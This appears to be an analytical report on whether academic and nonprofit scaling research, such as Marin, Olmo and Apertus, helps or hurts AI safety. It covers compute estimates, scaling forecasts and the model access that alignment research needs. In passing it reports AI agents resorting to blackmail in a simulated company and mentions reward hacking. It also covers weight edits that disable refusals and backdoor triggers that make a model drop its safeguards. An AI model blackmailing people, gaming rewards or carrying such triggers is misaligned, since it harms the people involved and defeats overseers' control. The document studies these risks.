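# Does Academic Participation in Frontier Scaling Research Help or Hurt AI Safety?

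## What the question means

Scaling research involves training AI models with more compute, data and parameters to make them more capable, and predicting the results. Companies do most of it. Universities, nonprofit institutes and open consortia also train large language models, the kind of system behind ChatGPT and Claude, and they usually publish how they did it. Among people who worry about the dangers of advanced AI, some welcome this work because it gives safety researchers knowledge that anyone can check. Others object that it spreads capabilities to more developers and pushes them all to move faster.

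The frontier means the most capable models at a given time and the compute used to train them. Academic projects work some way behind it. Klyman, Bao and colleagues (2024) judged in *Expanding Academia's Role in Public Sector AI* that no university in the world could build a system on a par with industry's, and that companies had more than a thousand times as much compute. Both academic and company training runs have grown a great deal since then. Academic participation in frontier scaling research therefore usually means working on the same problem at a smaller scale and publishing results that may also hold at a larger one.

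### Training compute and scaling laws

A language model is a mathematical function with billions of adjustable numbers, called parameters or weights. In pretraining, developers split a large body of text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and have the model predict each token from the ones before it. After each batch of predictions, an algorithm adjusts the parameters slightly to raise the probability the model assigns to the correct tokens. The loss measures the model's prediction error, and pretraining reduces it over billions or trillions of tokens.

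After pretraining, a model can continue a text but is a poor assistant. Post-training makes it a better one. Feuer (2026), in *Post-Training in the Open*, uses the term for everything developers do to a model after pretraining. Lambert (2026), in *Pushing Frontiers in Open Language Model Post-Training*, lists three methods: fine-tuning on example answers, tuning on people's preferences between answers, and reinforcement learning on tasks whose results a program can check. Much of the work of getting a model to refuse dangerous requests also happens at this stage.

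Training compute is the number of arithmetic operations that a developer spends on training, counted in FLOP (floating-point operations). For pretraining, a rough formula is enough:

C ≈ 6ND

In the approximation C ≈ 6ND, C is the training compute in FLOP, N is the number of parameters active for each token, and D is the number of training tokens. The 6 is the approximate number of operations per parameter for each token. Processing the token takes two, one multiplication and one addition. Working backwards through the model to find how each parameter should change takes about twice as many, which adds four.

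Marin, an open project that began at Stanford University, trained a set of models called Delphi to study scaling. The largest has 24.96 billion parameters and was trained on 628 billion tokens. The formula gives 9.4 × 10²² FLOP for that run, and the team's own figure is 10²³. Most of the gap is probably the computation used to relate tokens to one another, which the formula leaves out. For mixture-of-experts models, the formula counts only active parameters, because each token passes through only a few of many parallel blocks. Marin's biggest model has 535 billion parameters, of which 23 billion are active for any one token, and Hall (2026), in *Marin 535B-A23B launch note*, gave its training data as 18 trillion tokens. That is about 2.5 × 10²⁴ FLOP, or 25 times the compute of the largest Delphi run.

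A scaling law is a fitted formula that predicts a model's loss from its size, data or training compute. The usual procedure, as set out in *A Hitchhiker's Guide to Scaling Law Estimation*, is to train a family of models that differ only in parameter count and amount of data, and to extrapolate from them to a larger target. A common form is

L = E + A/N^α + B/D^β

where L is the loss and E is the part of it that no amount of scale removes. The other two terms shrink as the model and its data grow, with diminishing returns. Researchers fit the constants E, A, B, α and β to the small runs. Together with C ≈ 6ND, the fitted formula also shows how best to divide a fixed budget between a bigger model and more text.

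Delphi shows how accurately researchers can forecast the result of a large training run from small ones. The Marin team trained models at a series of compute budgets starting from 3 × 10¹⁸ FLOP, used the smaller ones to forecast the final loss of the 10²³ run, and put the forecast on record beforehand. The forecast was right to within 0.2% and took 300 times less compute than the run itself. University research can matter to companies with vastly more hardware because a finding about scaling may take little compute to make and still hold for models that no university could afford to train.

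Such forecasts have limits. Bukkapatnam and Karuturi, in *Conformalized Scaling Laws*, found in a simulation that the standard error bars are too narrow when a forecast reaches far beyond its data, yet developers rely on these forecasts for decisions that cost hundreds of millions of dollars. Loss is also only a proxy for ability. Below about 10²¹ FLOP, the Delphi models score near chance on standard tests while their underlying probabilities improve smoothly, so the team had to fit a second step to predict test scores from loss. And a forecast of loss doesn't predict whether a model will deceive its users or resist correction, which safety researchers would most like to know in advance.

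### What counts as academic participation

Academics take part in frontier scaling research in several ways. Some train large models, as Marin has done, and produce weights that other people can use. Some study scaling laws on small models, which are too weak to do much damage, but the formulas they derive are useful to anyone planning a larger run.

Publishing training methods is separate from releasing a model, because a competitor can benefit from a method without downloading the model. *Architecture Decisions for Marin 535B-A23B* (Dial, 2026) goes through the design of Marin's largest model component by component, with the evidence for each choice. The post includes a formula for calculating the learning rate (the size of each adjustment to the parameters) from the number of tokens, the width of the model and the batch size.

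Finally, many academics only study models that others have trained. In *Open Language Models*, Lambert (2026) names Meta's Llama and Alibaba's Qwen among the model families researchers have used this way. Strictly speaking, this isn't scaling research, but it belongs in the comparison because it is what a safety researcher without a training cluster would do instead.

The word "academic" is harder to define. Percy Liang, who created Marin, is a Stanford computer science professor who also co-founded two companies, Together AI and Simile AI, according to the biography for Liang's invited talk *Marin* (2026). Marin started at Stanford's Center for Research on Foundation Models, according to Google's *Training Marin 32B* (2025). About a year before its largest run, it joined Open Athena, a nonprofit, where Marin's full-time staff grew from one to ten. The Jen-Hsun and Lori Huang Foundation,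 whose co-founder runs the chipmaker Nvidia, gave the compute for that run. Tim O'Donnell, who works at Open Athena, described the organisation to Bushwick in *Meet our team* (2026) as "a third space between academia and industry".

In this report, a project is "academic" if it is run by a university, a public institute, a nonprofit or a consortium of such bodies, does not sell its models or access to them, and publishes what it learns so that outsiders can check it. Marin qualifies, as does the Allen Institute for AI (Ai2), a Seattle nonprofit that trains the Olmo models. A definition limited to work on a campus would exclude Ai2, and would have excluded Marin from about the time it became large enough to argue over. Publishing alone is too broad a test, because the Chinese company DeepSeek would pass it. Together AI does not qualify, even though Liang helped found it. A project can take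 company money and still be academic. It can also lose that status, as OpenAI did, which would have qualified in 2016 but no longer does.

### Degrees of openness

Academic projects differ in how much they release, as do companies. Lambert, who helped build the Olmo models, follows the researcher Irene Solaiman in treating openness as a spectrum, and four steps on that spectrum matter here.

Interface access, at the closed end, lets outsiders send text to a model that runs on the developer's machines and get text back, as with Claude and GPT. The developer can watch for misuse, change the model or cut off a user.

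An open-weight model is one whose trained parameters anyone can download, whether or not its data and code are public. Moonshot AI's Kimi K3 is a recent example. Users can run such a model on their own hardware, train it further and inspect its internal workings, and the developer cannot recall the copies.

A fully open model comes with its weights, training data, code and usually its intermediate checkpoints, which are copies of the model saved during training. *Olmo 3* (Lo, 2026) presents a family of such models and stresses that the extra material lets researchers intervene before the model reaches its final weights. Some releases fall in between, such as Nvidia's Nemotron models, for which Nvidia publishes much, but not all, of the underlying data.

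Open development, which goes further still, means publishing a training project's plans, logs, failures and results while it is under way. Kilaru and Hall (2025), in *Stanford's Marin foundation model*, described this as extending "open" to the whole scientific process behind a model. Marin promises to share "the code, the data, the experiments, the mistakes" in real time. During the 535-billion-parameter run, anyone could follow the loss on a public dashboard and compare it with the team's prediction.

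The largest practical gap is between open weights and full openness. In Stanford HAI's *Open-Weight Models Aren't Enough* (2026), James Landay, a director of the university's Institute for Human-Centered AI, says that open weights let people answer "Can I run this?", but that they also need the data and code to ask whether they can trust a model, improve it and build on it. Some research is impossible with weights alone, he says, such as tracing how the training data shaped a model's cultural assumptions, or trying new architectures at a scale where new behaviour appears. His institute's standard is the top tier of the Linux Foundation's Model Openness Framework, which requires code, tooling and either the training data or an account of it thorough enough to audit. "Trust" in this sense means that outsiders are able to check a model, not that they have checked it or that it will pass.

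### What would count as helping or hurting

Advanced AI is aligned if it does what its developers and users intend and stays open to their correction. It is misused if people employ it to do serious harm, for instance in a cyberattack or in making a weapon. A project helps AI safety if it raises the chance that advanced AI is aligned and not misused, and hurts if it lowers that chance. The measure is a counterfactual effect, the difference between what happens with the project and what would have happened without it:

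effect = P(good outcome with the project) − P(good outcome without it)

Nobody can observe both worlds, so the two probabilities are matters of judgement, but the definition still rules out some common mistakes. Suppose a university publishes a training method in March that a company would have published in June. The university is responsible only for the three months of earlier use. Benefits are counted the same way. If an alignment experiment on a university's model would have worked equally well on Qwen, the university's model added little to safety, however good the experiment was. In *Considerations for Governing Open Foundation Models*, Bommasani, Kapoor and colleagues similarly called for more attention to the "marginal risks" of open models, meaning the risks they add to those that exist anyway. A counterfactual effect includes marginal benefits as well.

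The same project can help safety in one way and hurt it in another. For example, a release might teach researchers a good deal about alignment and also give a criminal a better tool, in which case the answer depends on which effect is larger. The answer also depends on whether we compare all academic participation with none, or one more project with one fewer. Funders and research groups face the second choice, and the answer can differ from one project to the next.

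Most of the published case for academic participation rests on benefits other than safety. Stanford HAI's *Universities Must Reclaim AI Research for the Public Good* (2025) argues from scientific progress and the training of students. Interconnects' *Towards American Truly Open Models* argues from the pace of American research. Ai2's *Open by design* (2026) argues for reproducible science, saying that researchers without weights, data and methods are "left studying a black box". All of these arguments could be right even if academic participation made AI less safe. The Stanford essay counts it as a benefit of open research that "innovation accelerates", but someone who thinks AI is already advancing too fast to control would consider that acceleration harmful.

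### The two arguments

The argument that academic participation helps runs as follows.

1. To make advanced AI safe, researchers need experiments on large models whose training they can inspect and change.
2. Companies do not give outsiders that access, and academic projects do.
3. What researchers learn in this way holds for frontier models, and frontier developers make use of it.
4. The gain in safety is larger than the harm from whatever the same work adds to capabilities and misuse.
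5. So academic participation in scaling research helps.

Landay comes close to making the whole argument. He wants universities to build and study leading systems, and warns that closed models can fail or be breached in ways that outsiders cannot detect. He also worries about a few firms holding so much power. Lambert told a Harvard class on AI safety in October 2026 that "we need more openness to foster safety and long-term innovation". When Open Athena released *Marin's 535 billion parameter model training run launched* (2026), its founder, David Siegel, said that nobody should build the frontier of AI "inside a black box", although he spoke more about transparency and science than about alignment.

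The opposing argument has the same shape.

1. The methods and weights that academics publish make other developers and users more capable, or make them capable sooner, than they would otherwise have been.
2. Some of these people will be careless or malicious, and nobody can take a publication back.
3. More competitors, closer together, give each developer a reason to race, that is, to take less care in order to reach a capability before its rivals.
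4. These harms are larger than the gain from the safety research that the same work makes possible.
5. So academic participation in scaling research hurts.

Few people direct this argument at universities specifically. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a nonprofit in Berkeley, comes closest. It wants an international halt to superintelligence development that would also restrict research into more efficient training. Others hold only individual premises of the argument, mostly about companies' open-weight models. In 2026, Nvidia, Microsoft, Meta and more than 20 other firms published a letter against "premature restrictions" on such models. Anthropic did not sign it and disputes the claim that openness makes AI safer. By then the US government was considering whether to extend its scrutiny of new models to Chinese open-weight releases for national security reasons. Stephen Casper,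 who studies safeguards for AI models, accepts much of the second premise but not the conclusion. In his talk *Powerful Open-Weight AI Models*, he called the risks of open weights very important and expected them to grow in 2026, but also argued that developers have methods that can meaningfully reduce them.

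## What universities and open consortia have trained

Both arguments depend on how close academic models come to the frontier. A model far behind the frontier may be a poor substitute for the systems safety researchers worry about, but it also gives other developers little they don't already have.

### From BLOOM to OpenEuroLLM

In July 2022 a consortium called BigScience released BLOOM, one of the first very large language models from public research. More than a thousand researchers took part, most of them volunteers, and the AI company Hugging Face coordinated them. French public agencies provided the computing time on a supercomputer near Paris. BLOOM has 176 billion parameters, about as many as GPT-3, which OpenAI had trained two years earlier.

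EleutherAI, a volunteer group that became a nonprofit, built Pythia (2023) so that researchers could study how models change during training and with size, not to match company models. It trained 16 models of up to 12 billion parameters on the same text in the same order and saved 154 checkpoints of each.

Ai2 has been releasing fully open models since February 2024, and its Olmo 3, released in November 2025, has up to 32 billion parameters. The institute is preparing for larger models. Wiggers (2026) writes in *Introducing Olmo-core 3* that its new training software can handle mixture-of-experts models "into the trillion-parameter range" and will be used to train the next generation of Olmo.

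Two Swiss federal universities, EPFL and ETH Zurich, trained the model Apertus with the national supercomputing centre and released it in September 2025. OpenEuroLLM began the same year and brings together about 20 European universities, companies and computing centres. Its budget is €37.4 million, of which the European Union pays €20.6 million. OpenEuroLLM only partly fits the definition of an academic project used here, because some members are companies that sell AI. Its first models were small ones for comparing training data across languages.

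The compute figures in the table come from C ≈ 6ND, applied to each project's parameter and token counts.

| Project | Who took part | Who paid | Model | Compute (FLOP) | What the project published |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| BLOOM (2022) | BigScience, over 1,000 researchers | French public agencies | 176B parameters, 366B tokens | 3.9 × 10²³ | Weights, code, checkpoints, part of the data |
| Pythia (2023) | EleutherAI | Stability AI, a company (compute) | 12B parameters, 300B tokens | 2 × 10²² | Weights, code, data, checkpoints |
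| Olmo 3 (2025) | Ai2 | Paul Allen's estate, US National Science Foundation, Nvidia | 32B parameters, 5.5T tokens | 1.1 × 10²⁴ | Weights, code, data, checkpoints |
| Apertus (2025) | EPFL, ETH Zurich, Swiss National Supercomputing Centre | Swiss public funds | 70B parameters, 15T tokens | 6.3 × 10²⁴ | Weights, code, checkpoints, scripts to rebuild the data |
| OpenEuroLLM (from 2025) | About 20 European institutions and companies | European Union and members | First models: 2B parameters, 100B tokens | 1 × 10²¹ | Weights and data |
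| Marin 535B (2026) | Open Athena, with Stanford | Huang foundation (compute) | 535B parameters (23B active), 18T tokens | 2.5 × 10²⁴ | Plans, code, data recipe and logs, during the run |

Parameter counts alone would rank these models in the wrong order by training compute. BLOOM has two and a half times as many parameters as Apertus but took about a sixteenth of the compute, because the Swiss team behind Apertus trained it on 40 times as much text. Open Athena called its run "the largest open and live training run in history", but Apertus took about two and a half times as much compute, so by that measure the claim holds only if "live" excludes Apertus.

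### Marin's first two models

Marin has taken open development further than any other project, and its records document in unusual detail what a small team can do. David Hall and Percy Liang started it in 2024, planning to match Meta's Llama 3.1 8B, an open-weight model, with a fully open one. Google gave them access to 512 cores of its TPU chips. They trained on 12.75 trillion tokens and changed the recipe as new datasets came out. The team had not planned the phases in advance, according to Marin's retrospective. Hall reported that the model matched or beat Llama 3.1 8B on 16 of 19 tests. The run used about 6 × 10²³ FLOP, already more compute than BLOOM took.

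The 32-billion-parameter model that followed, in 2025, nearly failed. Google reported that one person kept the run going on most days. The run began on spare chips that Google could take back at any time. The loss repeatedly spiked and recovered for about 70,000 steps. Public observers disagreed about what this meant, and some told the team that the run was doomed. The team tried limiting the size of each update to the model's weights and skipping suspicious updates, but at 80,000 steps the spikes became impossible to contain.

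According to Marin's retrospective on the run, the team first rebuilt the internal state of the training algorithm, which helped for only a few thousand steps. Switching to a different algorithm also failed. The team then changed the model's architecture mid-run by adding QK-Norm, a step that keeps the numbers inside the attention mechanism (the part that relates tokens to one another) from growing too large. Training recovered within about 10 billion tokens and the jumps stopped. Researchers at Ai2 and Google DeepMind had already reported that QK-Norm helps. The Marin team had considered it at the start but left it out, partly from what it called "hubris" after the smaller model had trained smoothly.

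A second problem appeared near the end, when the model scored about 22 points below the weakest comparable model on GSM8K, a test of school mathematics. The team found that test questions were in the training data in a different format, and that this had made the model worse at the usual format. They discarded the final training phase, cleaned the data, fixed a fault in how they shuffled the text, and ran the phase again.

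The repaired Marin model averaged 65.2 over 19 tests, beating the 63.2 of Ai2's OLMo 2 32B, until then the best fully open model of its kind. It still trailed Alibaba's Qwen 2.5 32B, an open-weight model of the same size released the year before, in September 2024, which averaged 68.1. The gap was much larger on competition mathematics, where Qwen scored 36% and Marin 15%.

It had also relied heavily on companies. Datasets from Nvidia's Nemotron-CC collection made up 97% of the main training mixture. The model used Meta's architecture at first and Alibaba's after the repair, and it was trained on Google's chips.

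Hall thought the project could go no further with one full-time employee and borrowed hardware. Jeff Hammerbacher then offered to take Marin into Open Athena, the nonprofit he runs. He had founded it in 2024 with David Siegel and two others to bring frontier AI capabilities to academia. Open Athena now employs all ten of Marin's full-time engineers, so Stanford has a smaller part in the day-to-day work than the project's origins suggest.

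### Forecasting a run from smaller ones

The team had more or less improvised the settings of the 32B run. With Delphi, the set of models introduced earlier, it tried to develop a procedure for choosing such settings.

The procedure begins with a recipe that turns any compute budget into a complete set of training settings, so that nobody has to tune each run by hand. The learning rate, for example, shrinks as training gets longer by the factor

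(T₀/T)^0.3

where T is the number of training tokens and T₀ is 2.5 billion, the length of the reference run. For a run of 600 billion tokens, the factor is 0.19. Other things equal, each adjustment to the parameters is about a fifth as large as in the reference run.

The team then chose a series of compute budgets and trained several models at each one, ranging from small models that saw a lot of text to large models that saw little. Marin's *delphi 3e20 6.7Bparams 7Btokens* describes a model with 6.7 billion parameters, trained on 7 billion tokens with a budget of 3 × 10²⁰ FLOP. One token per parameter is an inefficient use of that compute. The largest Delphi model used about 25 tokens per parameter, and at that ratio the same budget would train a 1.4-billion-parameter model on 35 billion tokens. The team included inefficient models on purpose, because loss plotted against model size at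 a fixed budget makes a U-shaped curve, and finding the bottom requires points on both sides. The bottoms of the curves show the best loss at each budget, and the team extended the line through them to predict larger runs.

It kept models at 10²¹, 10²² and 10²³ FLOP out of the fit to test the prediction, and trained them from several random starting points to see how much of any error was due to chance. Publishing the forecast before the largest run showed that the curve had not been chosen to fit that run's result.

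Delphi's models were dense, meaning that every token passes through all the parameters. Marin then had to find out whether its forecasts would also work for mixture-of-experts models, and it did so in steps:

- A model with 32 billion parameters, 5 billion of them active, trained on 326 billion tokens to test how the model assigns tokens to experts.
- A model with 129 billion parameters, 16 billion active, trained on a trillion tokens. The team predicted a loss of 2.252 before it started and did slightly better, according to Backlist's *Marin preregistered the loss for a 1e23 FLOPs MoE run* (2026), which reposted Liang's account.
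- Snowball, with 67 billion parameters, 2 billion active, trained on 10 trillion tokens.

The last two each took about 10²³ FLOP. Both ended within 1% of their target loss and had no jumps at all, Dial reported.

A 1% miss is larger than it sounds because no amount of training can remove most of a model's loss. Using the constants from DeepMind's 2022 Chinchilla study in the loss formula given earlier, a 25-billion-parameter model trained on 600 billion tokens has a loss of about 2.0, of which 1.7 is irreducible. One per cent of the total is 0.02, or about 6% of the reducible part, and closing that gap would take roughly 50% more compute. By the same arithmetic, Delphi's 0.2% miss corresponds to about 8% of its compute. These figures are rough because the constants vary with the data, but they suggest that the mixture-of-experts forecasts were accurate enough to detect a failing run and much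 less precise than Delphi's.

### The 535-billion-parameter run

The Huang foundation's gift provided 768 of Nvidia's GB200 processors from July 15, 2026. They arrived several weeks early, and the team had to move its whole training system from Google's chips to Nvidia's. The team had set a December deadline, which left about 25 days to prepare, 80 to train and 15 to spare.

Dial, who chose the architecture, wrote that the main aim was the best possible model by December, and that the hardware's actual speed mattered more than elegance. Every week the team asked whether another week of tuning would produce a better model than launching at once. Dial also argued that a somewhat worse model is only somewhat less valuable to a project trying to approach the frontier, while a company that needs to be its users' first choice gains little from coming second. Marin could therefore use a cautious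 design, and it stayed close to the two earlier runs that had gone smoothly.

Memory was the first limit on the model's size. During training, each parameter takes up 16 bytes, including its gradient (the direction in which to adjust it) and the training algorithm's records. A model with 535 billion parameters therefore needs almost 8 tebibytes, while one processor has 185 gibibytes. The original plan was a model with 360 billion parameters, the largest that would fit on one rack of 64 working processors if each processor gathered the weights it needed before computing a layer.

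Wojdyla (2026) explains in *Expert parallelism at hero scale* that the team got past that limit by leaving the experts where they were and sending the tokens to them. Each token goes to eight of 384 experts, and two further experts process every token. This approach allowed a model about 50% larger with the same 23 billion active parameters. One drawback was that experts had a fixed capacity, so the system dropped 3.4% of token-to-expert assignments. The hardware ran at 21.5% of its theoretical peak.

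In the month before launch, the team ran as many tests as it could on the new hardware to find unexpected faults. It found a calculation error that occurred in about one run in ten, on about one step in 10,000. It also found a setting that had looked safe only because nobody had tested it at higher learning rates. At the planned learning rate, the worst spike in one part of the model was six times the typical value. It rose to 60 times the typical value when the learning rate was 20% higher, and to about 700 times when it was 40% higher. Such faults have many chances to appear in a run lasting months, and a larger team might have recovered more easily from a failed start.

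In *Curating 25 Trillion Tokens for LLM Pretraining*, Held (2026) built the training text from 152 open datasets and removed 2.13 trillion tokens of duplicates. After the trouble with GSM8K, test questions were now removed automatically by deleting any document that shared a run of 13 words with a test. Just over 1,000 small training runs then helped decide how often to use each kind of text. Most of the text came from a handful of developers.

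Training began in August and ended on November 5, nearly four weeks before the planned date of December 1. The hardware's speed allows a rough check of the formula's figure of 2.5 × 10²⁴ FLOP. A processor of this type can do about 2.5 × 10¹⁵ operations a second at peak. At 21.5% of that rate, 768 of them would do about 2.7 × 10²⁴ operations in eleven weeks, which agrees well with the formula.

Marin's earlier 32B model took about 1.2 × 10²⁴ FLOP to train. The new model has 17 times as many parameters but took only twice the compute.

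Before the run, the team published a forecast of the model's final loss on Paloma, a collection of texts from many sources. It based the forecast on runs 300 times smaller. In early September, when most of the training was still to come, Hall wrote that it was "lining up with our predictions".

However, comparing the final score with the forecast will be a weaker test than Delphi's. The team said at the outset that it would keep improving the model during the run, so its forecast was a minimum. It later changed the data mixture and how tokens are routed to the experts, and twice lengthened the context window. A score better than the forecast could be due to these changes, luck or an overly cautious forecast. A clearly worse score would be more informative, because missing the forecast even with the improvements would count against the forecasting method.

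Pretraining also doesn't settle how useful the model will be after post-training, and Snowball is the best guide to that so far. Feuer estimated that it was nine to fifteen months behind the best open-weight models of similar size, and about level with GPT-OSS, the open-weight models that OpenAI released in August 2025. Snowball's average rank was slightly better than that of GPT-OSS, but well within the margin of error. Since the comparison was with small open-weight models, Snowball must be further behind the actual frontier.

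### The distance from the companies

Epoch AI, a research institute that tracks AI development, estimated that xAI used about 5 × 10²⁶ FLOP to train Grok 4, released in July 2025. That is 200 times the compute used for Marin's largest run and 80 times that used for Apertus. About half of Grok 4's compute seems to have gone into reinforcement learning, so its pretraining alone used closer to 100 times as much as Marin's largest run.

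Companies have released much stronger models since then and rarely publish their training compute. Epoch AI found that the compute of frontier models was growing four to five times a year. If that rate continued until November 2026, the largest runs would now be above 3 × 10²⁷ FLOP, more than a thousand times Marin's. That may be too high, because growth has not been steady. For example, Epoch AI judged that OpenAI trained GPT-5 with less compute than GPT-4.5. It seems safest to treat 200 as a low estimate.

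The gap used to be much smaller. When BLOOM came out in 2022, Google's PaLM, which was among the largest models whose details were public, had taken about six times as much compute to train. The compute used in academic runs grew by a factor of 16 from BLOOM to Apertus, but company runs have grown faster.

Marin's run used about an eighth of the compute that Epoch AI estimates for GPT-4, which OpenAI trained in 2022, and about three quarters of what the Chinese company DeepSeek used to pretrain its V3 model, released at the end of 2024. In raw scale, the best-equipped open lab in the United States is roughly where a leading developer of open-weight models was two years ago. Training methods have since improved, so Marin's model could well turn out better than both GPT-4 and V3.

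*Trends in AI Supercomputers* (Pilz et al., 2025) found that companies' share of the computing power in AI supercomputers rose from 40% in 2019 to 80% in 2025. The largest system it found, xAI's Colossus, had 200,000 chips, while Marin had 768 newer ones. Stanford's *AI Index Report 2025* attributed nearly 90% of 2024's notable models to industry, up from 60% in 2023. Most university groups have far fewer resources than Marin, so averages for "academia" hide a second gap between a few well-funded projects and everyone else.

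With a gap this large, academic projects are very unlikely to be the first to reach a dangerous capability by scaling up. Their models are also unlikely to be the most capable ones a criminal could download, as long as companies keep releasing the weights of stronger ones. But the gap also weakens the argument that academic participation helps, because some of the behaviour that most concerns safety researchers may appear only in models that academics can't train.

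The gap is much weaker evidence about the influence of methods. A Delphi run of 10²³ FLOP takes about a five-thousandth of the compute that Epoch AI estimates for Grok 4, so a company needs little compute to check what Marin finds at that scale. But a finding makes a difference only if the company didn't already know it, and Marin deliberately built much of its largest model from parts that other developers had tried. Marin's forecasting and public record of failures look more distinctive than its architecture.

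Marin's openness has not yet attracted many outside contributors either. Snowball was the first Marin model with substantial contributions from researchers outside Stanford and Open Athena. People at Berkeley and the Jülich Supercomputing Centre in Germany worked on its post-training. For now, the project's scale depends far more on donors than on outside contributors, and the Huang foundation's grant supports its compute for a year.

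## Whether alignment research needs large open models

The case for academic participation starts from the idea that researchers need large models whose training they can inspect and change. People who make this case often treat three claims as one. The first is that alignment research needs capable models. The second is that it needs those models' weights, training data and checkpoints, because answers from a company's interface are not enough. The third is that universities and nonprofits must therefore train such models themselves. Each claim can be true without the next. For example, a researcher who needs only a capable model with open weights can use one that Alibaba already releases for free instead of training one.

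### How capable the models must be

Anthropic's *Core views on AI safety* (2023) gave four reasons for doing safety research on frontier models. Many of the most serious problems might arise only in systems close to human ability. Some safety methods work only on large models. One is debate, in which models argue against each other in front of a judge. Researchers also need to learn how safety methods and properties change as models grow, because they are worried about future models. Finally, Anthropic expected that if large models are very dangerous, only work on large models could prove it. The company acknowledged that research done for the sake of safety could hasten the deployment of dangerous technology.

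In *Planning for AGI and beyond*, from the same year, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, wrote that safety and capabilities often have to advance together, and that OpenAI's best safety work had come from working with its most capable models. Both companies sell access to such models, so they had a commercial interest in this conclusion, though that doesn't make it wrong. If it holds for most safety research, academic projects can't offer much, because their models are so far behind the frontier.

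The published record only partly supports the two companies. In 2026 an analyst used annual surveys of the field to collect 521 AI safety papers and blog posts from 2019 to 2025. The analyst then had a language model, GPT-5.6 Sol, grade how much the main result of each depended on frontier models. Forty-four had too little evidence to judge, and the other 477 fell into four levels.

| Score | Meaning | Number | Share | Example |
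|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | The result needs no experiments on AI models | 59 | 12.4% | Proofs about reward hacking, in which a system exploits flaws in its stated goal |
| 2 | Smaller, older or specialised models are enough | 248 | 52.0% | A training method against unforeseen failures, tested on Llama 2 7B |
| 3 | Stronger models improve the work, but the main result also appears below the frontier | 157 | 32.9% | Tests of whether AI agents resort to blackmail in a simulated company |
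| 4 | The result depends on frontier models | 13 | 2.7% | Training OpenAI's o1 to reason about written safety rules before it answers |

Nearly two thirds of the work (64.4%) needed no frontier model, and only 13 contributions could not have established their main result without one. The most cited work relied on frontier models more often. In the top quarter by citations per year, 44.8% needed no frontier model and 7.3% depended on one. Papers with authors at frontier companies also scored higher for dependence on frontier models, but only nine of them reached the top level, compared with three of the other papers.

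The differences between fields were larger. All 43 papers on theory scored 1 or 2, as did 86.5% of the 104 on interpretability, the study of what happens inside a model. Of the papers on evaluations, which measure what models can and will do, 62.5% scored 3. Work on controlling and monitoring models that may be untrustworthy had the largest share of papers at the top level, at 8.9%. That makes sense, because testing a safeguard on a model too weak to get around it shows little about whether the safeguard works.

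These figures have weaknesses. The analyst checked only ten of the grades by hand. GPT-5.6 Sol agreed on five and was one level off on the rest, usually too high. None of the ten involved the top level, so nobody has checked how accurately it identifies work that depends on frontier models. The low share of work at the top level seems fairly stable, because only 5% reached that level when the analyst regraded 100 contributions with instructions slanted towards finding such dependence. Citations are a poor measure of value, since citation rates vary between fields and databases often miss blog posts. The collection also leaves out unpublished work inside companies, where most research that depends on frontier models probably takes place.

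A bigger problem is that the figures only record what researchers did with the models they had, and a researcher who can't get access to a frontier model will choose a question that doesn't require one. The favourable argument also depends on results holding for stronger models, which a low score doesn't show.

A model below the frontier can still be too large for a university to train. DeepSeek-R1, one of the models below the frontier in the blackmail experiments, resorted to blackmail in 79% of trials of the main scenario. DeepSeek built R1 on V3, whose pretraining took more compute than Marin's largest run. The result shows that researchers could study this behaviour without the very best model, but they still used a model trained by a company.

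The correlation Altman described between safety and capabilities could also come from how safety is measured. *Safetywashing* (2024) compared scores on safety benchmarks with general ability across dozens of models, and found that many of the benchmarks correlate strongly with both general ability and training compute. On such a benchmark, a developer can report progress on safety just by training a bigger model. Research to raise those scores will seem to need capable models, but it may add little to what scaling would have achieved anyway.

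Anthropic's claim seems right for only part of the field. Researchers who evaluate or try to contain advanced models need models close to the frontier, which academic projects can't supply. Much work on theory, interpretability and the effects of training doesn't need them, although its results become more convincing when someone repeats them on a stronger model.

### What each level of access permits

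Auditors distinguish "black-box" access, which shows an outsider only a model's inputs and outputs, from "white-box" access, which also includes its weights and internal workings. *AI Forensics Across White-, Grey-, and Black-Box Access* (2026) counts training data as part of white-box access, while *Frontier AI Auditing* (2026) puts it in a separate category with source code and training records. The separate category suits open models better, because anyone can download Qwen's weights and still not know what text Alibaba trained it on. Three levels of access matter for alignment research.

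| Access | What a researcher can do | A question it makes possible |
|---|---|---|
| Interface | Send prompts, compare answers, and sometimes fine-tune within the developer's limits | Does the model change a correct answer when the user objects? |
| Weights | Read and alter the model's internal states, fine-tune it freely, compress it or merge it with another | Which layers make the model refuse a dangerous request, and can someone disable them? |
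| Data and checkpoints | Search the training text, follow a behaviour through training, and train again with a change | Which documents taught the model to give in to users, and when did it start? |

The best evidence on how research with a model's weights differs from research through an interface is *The Use of Open Models in Research* (Miller, Hoffmann and Gelles, 2025), a study from Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology. It covers more than 250 papers that needed a model's weights and more than 130 that used closed models. Researchers with closed models did almost nothing except prompt them. Of the papers that needed weights, 67% involved fine-tuning a model, 27% examining its internals and 27% compressing it.

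Researchers can answer many safety questions by prompting a model, but the developer controls the conditions. When one group tested the mathematical ability of ChatGPT and GPT-4 through OpenAI's website, they couldn't tell exactly which version they were using or adjust how random its answers were. Developers also withdraw old models, and then nobody can repeat the experiments run on them. OpenAI let outsiders fine-tune some models, but it accepted at most 512 megabytes of data and reported only a few measures of loss and accuracy, so researchers couldn't see what had changed inside the model.

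Researchers in Singapore used the weights of Llama 2 and Mistral models to identify and edit several layers critical to safety, which no interface would have allowed. The edited models resisted jailbreaks, which are prompts designed to get past a model's refusals, and still performed well on harmless requests. Another group found that small edits to a single layer could instead produce unethical answers about subjects such as biotechnology. Access to internal states also helps researchers detect hidden behaviours and weaknesses. *Expanding External Access To Frontier AI Models For Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (2026) points to attacks on those states that reveal such problems more accurately than sampling a model's answers does.

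Most of the open models that Miller and colleagues studied had between 7 and 70 billion parameters, small enough to run on one processor or a small cluster. Olmo 3 and Apertus are in the same range, so academic projects do train models of the size that researchers use. But none of the eight model families in the study came from a university, and none had public pretraining data, so the study provides good evidence for the value of open weights but almost none about the value of open data. Miller and colleagues named BLOOM and OLMo as models that would allow deeper study of how training data affects a model's behaviour, biases and risks.

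Training data and checkpoints could help an investigator trace a model's behavior to its source. Suppose a model has a back door that makes it drop its safeguards whenever a prompt contains a secret phrase. An investigator who could only send prompts might try millions and never find the phrase. With the weights, the investigator might notice that some part of the model responds strangely to certain words. The training data could then help them find the documents that created the back door, and the checkpoints could show roughly when it began to work, narrowing the search to text used in training up to that point.

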